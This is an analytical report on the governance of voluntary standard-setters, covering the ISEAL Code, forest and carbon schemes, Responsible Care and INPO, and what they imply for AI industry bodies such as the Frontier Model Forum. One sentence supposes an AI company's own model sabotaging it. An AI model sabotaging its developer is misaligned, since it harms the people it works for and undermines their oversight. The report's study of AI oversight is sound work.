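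- Public consultation: a new standard needs at least two rounds of public comment, and a revision at least one. ISEAL's guidance suggests 60 days for a first round and 30 for a second. The scheme must publish the comments, or accurate summaries, and explain how it considered each important issue.

- Regular review: the scheme must review each standard at least every five years. It may leave the text unchanged if it publishes its reasons.

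- Oversight of auditors: someone independent of the auditors must check their work and have the authority to act when they break the rules.

- Complaints: anyone must be able to complain about the scheme, its auditors or the companies it certifies. The scheme must set deadlines and regularly publish a summary of the cases it has closed.

- Research on results: over five years, the scheme must publish findings on whether it achieves its aims and whether it causes unintended harm. Some of this research must examine whether the scheme caused the changes it observes.

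- Public information: the scheme must disclose who owns it, who sits on its main governing bodies and where its income comes from.

The Code does not require an NGO veto like the FSC's. It also doesn't require a scheme to publish how its members voted, so the FSC could leave out the vote shares in Panama without breaching it. None of its auditing clauses restricts who pays the auditor, so a developer can hire and pay the firm that checks its carbon project.

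### How ISEAL judges compliance

ISEAL says that schemes pay fees to take part in its compliance programme. ISEAL then hires an independent evaluator, who reviews the scheme's documents and decides whether it complies (ISEAL, *What is ISEAL Code Compliant?*). The scheme must correct any faults by a deadline, and ISEAL publishes the improvements. If a scheme disputes a finding, the case goes to ISEAL's Membership Committee, whose five to seven members are all staff of member schemes.

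An evaluator can learn from documents whether a complaints procedure has deadlines, but not whether villagers near a plantation dare to use it. The FSC's accreditation body, ASI, makes both office and field visits when it checks auditors.

ISEAL can suspend the status of a scheme that fails to comply, and the scheme must then stop advertising that status. If the scheme doesn't provide enough evidence that it has fixed the problem, ISEAL withdraws the status. ISEAL's *Suspended and withdrawn ISEAL Community Members* lists one suspended scheme, the Sustainable Eel Group, and no withdrawals by ISEAL in the previous three years. ISEAL suspended the group in September 2025 because it had not reported changes that could affect its reputation or compliance. All the listed breaches were failures to notify ISEAL, so the case is little guide to how ISEAL would treat a scheme that reported everything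 but had weak rules.

The certification scheme GLOBALG.A.P. gave up its ISEAL membership in January 2024, and GoodWeave gave up its Code Compliant status in February 2025.

### Where the four sustainability bodies stand

The FSC and Gold Standard are both Code Compliant, but they earned the status under the older codes. ISEAL paused its evaluations when the new Code took effect and planned to resume them in October 2025. Schemes have until October 2029 to pass, according to ISEAL's *Forest Stewardship Council*.

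The earlier evaluations led to modest changes. The FSC agreed to clarify who reviews its risk management plan, improved its public data on results, and published a summary of a biodiversity study that used traces of DNA from the environment. According to ISEAL's page on Gold Standard, the organisation took steps to keep its technical committee balanced and commissioned an outside evaluation of its main programme, including unintended effects. None of the listed changes concerned the formal power Gold Standard's NGO supporters lost in 2017.

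Gold Standard gave auditors the final decision on certification during the pause. It said it had designed this approach in line with the ISEAL Code, but this was its own assessment, because ISEAL was not evaluating anyone at the time.

PEFC and Verra were not among the members shown on ISEAL's website in November 2026. Membership is voluntary, so their absence does not mean they would fail an evaluation. The Integrity Council has approved Verra under separate criteria that include governance and transparency, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Integrity Council confirms Verra and ART meet its high-integrity benchmark*.

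The national bodies that accredit PEFC's auditors must follow ISO/IEC 17011, according to the accreditor IAS. ISEAL requires the same standard of any accreditation body that oversees a scheme's auditors. National accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, under a system described in PEFC's agreement with their international association, IAF (IAF, 2025). IAF closed on 1 January 2026 and now directs visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation, according to IAF's *PEFC* (2025).

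### Seven requirements, seven cases

ISEAL did not give the marks below, though those for the FSC and Gold Standard rely partly on its earlier evaluations. "Partly met" means the evidence shows compliance with only part of a requirement, and "not known" means there is too little evidence to decide.

| Requirement | FSC | PEFC | Gold Standard | Verra | FMF | Developer frameworks | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
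| Balanced decisions | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not known |
| Public consultation with published responses | Met | Not known | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not known |
| Review every five years | Not known | Met | Met | Not known | Not known | Met | Not known |
| Independent oversight of auditors | Met | Met | Met | Met | Does not fit | Partly met | Not known |
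| Complaints open to everyone | Met | Not known | Met | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Published research on results | Met | Not known | Met | Not known | Not met | Partly met | Not known |
| Public information on governing bodies and income | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met | Not known |

The FSC's only doubtful mark is for reviewing its standards. ISEAL records that the FSC reviewed them in 2019 and decided not to revise them. Another review was due by 2024, but ISEAL's page does not mention one. The Code allows the FSC to own ASI, because an overseer has to be independent of the auditors but not of the standard-setter.

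PEFC gets only partial credit for balanced decision-making because its national members can outvote everyone else. Gold Standard's expert committee has a balanced mix of backgrounds, but any one member can block a newcomer, so the committee isn't open to all. Gold Standard's public information includes the names of its board members and its fees, but not a summary of its income.

Verra's board chooses its own successors and reserves no seats for any group. Verra says NGOs such as the Wildlife Conservation Society and The Nature Conservancy have sat on the steering committee for its separate standard on communities and biodiversity, but its committees only advise. Verra does better at overseeing auditors. It can sanction them, and by spring 2026 it had published data on their performance.

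### Evidence on the Frontier Model Forum

The FMF falls outside the Code's scope because it certifies nothing and has no label. It has no auditors, so the requirement on auditors cannot apply to it. The requirements on balance, consultation and review still make sense for it, because any group that writes rules for others can listen to outsiders and reconsider its decisions.

The FMF fails the balance criterion because its member companies appoint the whole board and NGOs cannot join. It gets partial credit for consultation because it has invited comments on its scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, but it has not promised to publish the comments or explain its response. The comment period lasts at most 50 days, and ISEAL's rules require a second round of consultation for a new standard.

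The FMF has not announced a timetable for reviewing its guidance. It was founded in 2023, so none of its guidance is yet five years old. There is also too little evidence to judge how it handles outside complaints. In the year to June 2024 it had no whistleblower policy, which the Code requires separately.

The FMF has reported on its results only with a general claim that sharing information made its members' models safer. The Code would allow a scheme five years to publish research on its results, so the FMF could still improve this mark by 2028. It already meets the requirement on public information, because it names its directors in its annual report and says that members' fees fund it.

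None of this would require the FMF to reveal dangerous details. ISEAL's transparency principle protects confidential information, so the FMF could explain how it handled comments on its scale without describing any jailbreaks.

### Evidence on developers' own frameworks

A company that writes a safety framework only for itself both sets the standard and is assessed against it. ISEAL's requirement of balance is hard to apply here, since nobody expects outsiders to vote on every rule inside a company. But the frameworks also cover risks to people outside the company, who have no part in the decisions. Anthropic's procedure for amending its policy does not include public consultation either.

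The Code requires a review at least every five years. The frameworks easily meet this requirement because companies revise them far more often. But the Code sets no minimum time between reviews, so a company could meet the requirement while repeatedly loosening its rules.

The consultation requirement would slow such changes down. If each of Anthropic's five revisions between February and July 2026 had needed 60 days of public comment, consultation alone would have taken 300 days. Such delays would matter in AI, where Demis Hassabis wants to update tests every three months. The Code lets a scheme make urgent changes without consulting first if they correct unintended harm, such as when a pesticide ban leads farmers to use something worse. The scheme must justify the urgency publicly and include the change in its next consultation. An AI company could use a similar rule to tighten a safeguard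 immediately. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause would be harder to justify under such a rule, because the company's reasons concerned competition and the risk from other developers.

When a scheme does its own auditing, the Code requires it to limit the conflict of interest, for instance by publishing an outside overseer's findings. METR's published reviews of Anthropic partly serve this purpose, but METR lacks the authority that ISEAL requires of overseers.

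The evidence on complaints is limited. Anthropic's rewards programme is for reporting technical flaws, so someone who thinks the company broke its own policy needs a different channel.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports earn partial credit for research on results because they examine how dangerous its models are rather than whether the policy made them safer. The mark for public information is also partial because Google DeepMind is less clear than Anthropic and OpenAI about who makes decisions under its framework.

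### What SAFA could still adopt

SAFA has no charter, board or published standard, so every mark is "not known". Nobody has reported who would check the work of the auditors it approves or how outsiders could complain.

SAFA's founders could adopt most of ISEAL's requirements before the launch. The two rounds of consultation would take about three months at the suggested lengths, so if SAFA published a first draft in January 2027, it could finish consulting in April. It could name its funders and board members on the first day. Balance would be the hardest requirement for the founders, because they would have to give up control over the rules that apply to them.

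### Can ISEAL judge its own members?

ISEAL's legal members, which include its Code Compliant schemes and accreditation bodies such as ASI, elect most of its board. According to ISEAL's *Governance*, seven of the eleven directors come from member organisations. One of the seven is from Gold Standard. Another is from the FSC, which ISEAL evaluates, and a third is from ASI, which the FSC owns.

ISEAL has some protection against its members' influence. The evaluator, rather than the board, makes the first decision on compliance. Outsiders fill two thirds of the Technical Committee, which approves the content of the Code, and the board may judge only whether the committee followed the right process. But the members' own staff decide disputes, where a scheme has the most to gain from favourable treatment.

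Members have less financial influence. ISEAL's income was £6.1 million in 2024, of which members contributed £1.3 million, or about £27,000 each on average. Most of the rest came from grants, including some from the Swiss and British governments. ISEAL could afford to lose a member scheme that objected to a ruling, though it acknowledges that losing a large donor would be a challenge.

Like the FMF, ISEAL is a membership body, but four of its directors, including the chair, come from outside its membership. The FMF has no outside directors.

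### Do compliant schemes get better results?

The Code requires schemes to study their results but sets no minimum standard for those results. A scheme could publish sound research showing that it had not protected any forest, explain what it would change and still comply.

The rule on recognising other standards has a similar weakness. Before recognising another standard, a scheme must find it equivalent to its own, but ISEAL's guidance lets the scheme compare written requirements instead of actual performance. A scheme that compares only the texts could easily miss a difference like the one between Gold Standard's main cookstove method and the less accurate UN method it also accepted.

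Researchers who study best practice have mostly examined why schemes adopt it. In *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, van der Ven (2015) statistically analysed eco-labels in many industries to explain why only some follow good procedures. His book *Beyond Greenwash* argues that this depends more on which companies use a label than on who created it. Labels aimed at large retailers tend to adopt better practices because those retailers want protection from criticism. But van der Ven measures credibility by whether a scheme follows best practice, so his findings cannot show that best practice leads to better results.

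*Institutional Design of Voluntary Sustainability Standards Systems*, an economics discussion paper, linked schemes' membership in associations that set standards for standard-setters, such as ISEAL, to "producer-friendliness", which concerns the costs that producers bear. Lower costs may help small farmers join a scheme, but they are not evidence of healthier forests or fewer emissions.

WWF's comparison of the FSC, PEFC and a Malaysian scheme (WWF 2021) is not an independent check either, because its scoring criteria draw partly on ISEAL's codes (WWF 2018) and WWF helped to found the FSC.

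The limited direct evidence from these cases does not favour the compliant schemes. The FSC had long belonged to ISEAL, but its label did no better than PEFC's in the Swedish study. Gold Standard is Code Compliant, yet its simplified cookstove method led to severe over-crediting. A fairer test would follow many schemes before and after they became compliant, because schemes that apply may already have been better run than those that do not.

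## Which design features went with capture or credibility

ISEAL judges a scheme's procedures as a whole, but some features may matter more than others. The four forest and carbon bodies differ in several ways:

| | FSC | PEFC | Gold Standard | Verra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Environmental NGOs, with companies | Forest owners | NGOs | Business groups and a non-profit |
| Can outsiders block a rule? | Yes | No | Not since 2017 | No |
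| Main income | Fees based on certified companies' turnover | Members' fees | Fees per credit | Fees per tonne claimed |
| Auditors | Separate firms, paid by the client | Separate firms, paid by the client | Separate firms, paid by the client | Separate firms, paid by the client |
| Notable sanction | Cut off whole corporate groups | Suspended a national scheme | Limited credits for all water projects | Had 5 million credits cancelled |

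All four use the same arrangement for auditing, so comparing them cannot show what separate auditors achieve.

### Founders and written rules

In both sectors, the body that NGOs founded was stricter in at least one important way. The FSC's American rules demanded more than those of the SFI, PEFC's largest scheme, and Gold Standard refused the forest projects that Verra accepted.

Research on other labels suggests the same. *Institutional design of ecolabels* (2020) compared the environmental performance, monitoring and compliance rules of 189 labels by who sponsored them. LSE Business Review's *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (2018) found that independently sponsored labels had the strongest rules.

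Who founded a body explains its results less well. The FSC's auditors missed illegal timber in Romania, and Gold Standard's simplified cookstove method led to severe over-crediting. WWF, which helped found Gold Standard, had no obvious reason to want false carbon credits, but good intentions were no substitute for measuring how often families used their new stoves.

The founders also differed less than the labels "NGO" and "industry" suggest. Mark Kenber helped set up Gold Standard before he started the project that became Verra, and two large environmental NGOs supported Verra's decision to admit forest projects.

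### What a veto can protect

Only the FSC lets environmental and social groups block a change to the rules. This makes its looser rule on intact forests less suspicious.

Gold Standard is a counter-example because it did not loosen its rules when its NGO supporters lost their formal power. A body can therefore stay strict for years without an NGO veto, though Gold Standard's structure does not guarantee that it will remain strict.

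A veto also does not control how a body applies its rules. The FSC board, for example, was at first reluctant to cut ties with the timber company Schweighofer.

Many bodies give NGOs seats without a veto. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and other groups set standards together. The 40 included the FSC and PEFC but neither carbon registry. Of those that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% had both industry and civil-society representatives. Only 13% included people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers or communities near mines, and they never held a majority.

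MSI Integrity, a non-profit, spent ten years interviewing hundreds of people and reviewing more than 1,500 pages of procedures. It concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed to protect human rights, though they were useful for learning and building trust. It partly blamed their decision-making rules, under which NGOs usually need companies' support to pass a reform. NGOs also have less money and time to keep arguing for one, so delay helps keep the existing rules in place.

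Almost every initiative in the study had civil-society representatives, so MSI Integrity could not compare them with similar bodies that had none. Its findings are good evidence that giving civil society a seat is not enough, but they don't show that it makes no difference. MSI Integrity also judged the initiatives on human rights, and a scheme that does badly on that measure could still protect forests.

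### Money from the companies covered

All four bodies get most of their income from the industries they cover, so comparing them can't show whether independent funding makes a difference. The two that charge by the credit or tonne both issued far too many credits, as one would expect from the incentive. But carbon savings are also harder to measure than most things a forest auditor checks, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the fee from the difficulty of the measurement. Gold Standard also limited its water credits even though this was likely to reduce its income.

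### Responsible Care, before and after auditors

The American chemical industry provides a better test of auditing, because it ran the same programme first without independent auditors and then with them.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to follow it.

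The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed themselves every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the end of the 1990s.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

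Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. They improved more slowly in the simpler models, but this difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That second test was weak because it relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so members could truthfully advertise great progress, though Responsible Care may not have caused it.

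In 2005 the programme made third-party certification compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce waste, but the company does not have to reduce it by any particular amount.

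Responsible Care did better on accidents, even before it had auditors. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

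Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own plant and kills their own workers, whereas people outside the company bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, self-regulation works best against harms that companies would suffer themselves.

The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, then less once the industry had formed a self-regulatory body. Member companies could therefore benefit even if their emissions fell no faster than those of other companies.

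### Sanctions and published data

Each of the four forest and carbon bodies has imposed a serious sanction, unlike Responsible Care in its early years. Their main weakness was in detecting breaches. An NGO exposed Schweighofer, and Verra learned about the false cookstove surveys from the company that had submitted them. PEFC, however, did find for itself the faults that led it to suspend the Swiss scheme.

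Published data helped outsiders find errors that auditors had approved. Researchers could recalculate cookstove credits from the projects' own figures, without visiting households. In Sweden, by contrast, researchers had to telephone forest owners to find out who had a certificate. The carbon registries' record may therefore look worse partly because their claims are easier to check.

Publication did not prevent over-crediting, but it let researchers point to specific errors, and the Integrity Council later refused some of the worst methods.

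Many other bodies publish less. MSI Integrity found that only half of the initiatives that monitored compliance put their reports online. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 named those they had suspended or expelled. Only 7 of the 27 with a complaints procedure disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints.

### An industry body that worked

Many experts consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) effective, although it looks like an obvious candidate for capture. American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant, and their chief executives hold most of the seats on its board. NGOs have no veto, and INPO does not publish its inspection results.

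The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. A third of the team were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from the industry, and those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company being inspected.

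INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

INPO could also rely on outside pressure, most importantly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting the plant, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

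The companies' shared insurer also has influence, because it charges less to insure plants with good grades and a company that left INPO would have to show that it had equivalent oversight. But insurance alone was not enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that nuclear operators already had liability insurance from another insurer at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. It suggests that an insurer owned by the companies is better at making them cooperate.

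The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also faced less competition than most businesses. King and Lenox list this among the differences between INPO and Responsible Care.

INPO had enough money to do its work. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, 33 times the FMF's latest revenue, without adjusting for inflation. Each company pays according to how many reactors it owns, so INPO does not lose income when it gives a low grade.

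American nuclear plants now have fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought INPO had contributed to the nuclear industry's improvement, but the NRC was inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to separate their effects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both bodies' inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned INPO's dependence on industry money.

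The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). He has some interest in praising INPO, because he has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. INPO has struggled to attract start-ups. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

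### When the standard-setter is also a lobbyist

James Ellis of INPO says its exclusive focus on nuclear safety is one reason it works. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying for oil companies. An industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could already achieve. The government then adopted many of these standards as regulations, including their weaknesses.

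Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate among offshore rig workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The US national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. It recommended that any new safety body for the industry be separate from the American Petroleum Institute.

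This is a warning for the FMF, which says it does not lobby but whose board is mostly policy and public affairs staff. It is also a warning for lawmakers who base rules on companies' own safety frameworks.

### How far four cases can go

Four bodies are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Even if each of the six features were only a yes or no, there would be 64 combinations, and four bodies can cover at most four of them. Some features also occur together, as in the FSC, which has NGO founders, a veto for outsiders and a sanction for whole corporate groups. Any of these could explain its stricter rules.

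Each sector helpfully has one body founded by NGOs and one founded by industry, but results can't be compared across the two sectors. Forest researchers measure deforestation, wildlife or damaged habitat, while carbon researchers count credits per tonne of emissions avoided. Nobody can say whether nine credits per tonne is a worse failure than a label that made no measurable difference to Swedish forests.

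The chemical and nuclear studies add more companies, but each still covers one programme in one country. INPO's success and Responsible Care's disappointing emissions record fit the idea that sanctions matter, but they fit equally well with the idea that self-regulation works when companies have few competitors.

### Why AI bodies may need stronger design

Frontier AI has only a few developers, just as nuclear power had only 26 companies, so the AI developers' chief executives could meet in one room and put pressure on one another. They also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a disaster at one AI company could damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry.

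But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear companies did. The same paper points out that many are losing money and may fear falling behind more than they fear a rare catastrophe. So each has a reason to skimp on safety, since the others would share the damage to the industry's reputation.

AI bodies also lack the FSC's main source of power, which is buyers' preference for certified products, because no certified AI model exists. INPO had no consumer label either, but the regulator and the insurer backed it. AI insurance was still at an early stage in late 2025 and covered only small and medium-sized accidents.

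Secrecy makes outside checks difficult. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. No comparable public record shows how often each AI company's safeguards fail. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it tells the NRC about serious problems. An AI body could likewise report its findings to someone with the power to act without publishing them.

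The most important difference for AI may be timing. The chemical and nuclear industries created their programmes after disasters, and Verra replaced its forest methods only after issuing hundreds of millions of credits. Gold Standard could make up for excess water credits by retiring others, but an AI company could not undo a pandemic that its model had helped someone start. An AI body therefore has to find faults before they cause serious harm, with less evidence than journalists had about carbon credits.

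In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices.

Industry self-regulation also cannot bind a company that refuses to join or someone who modifies an open model, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes. Stronger rules for members would not solve this problem and could make staying outside more attractive.

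### Why the comparison may mislead

AI companies may have better reasons to control their worst risks than carbon developers had to count honestly. An AI company would suffer if its own model sabotaged it or a thief stole the model. The fall in chemical accidents suggests that companies respond to dangers to themselves. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic suspended general releases without an outside body forcing them. This argument is weaker for harms that fall mostly on other people, such as a biological attack.

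The FSC's slow system of vetoes would also suit AI tests poorly, since they may need frequent updates. That is a reason not to give every group a veto over each test, but it is no reason to keep outsiders from checking the results.

Forest labels filled a gap in government regulation, whereas the European Union and several American states already have laws on frontier AI. A private AI body may therefore need fewer powers of its own, as long as it gives regulators the information they need.

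INPO is an imperfect comparison for AI because nuclear inspectors visit fixed sites with a small number of known designs. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned against copying INPO wholesale even for oil drilling, where technology and locations vary more. AI models change faster still. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars are generally optimistic about adapting nuclear safety rules to AI, but it also lists obstacles, including models whose workings are hard to understand and safety goals that may be ambiguous. AI evaluators do not always agree on which results are dangerous, whereas INPO's inspectors could recognise a hazard such as a sleeping operator.
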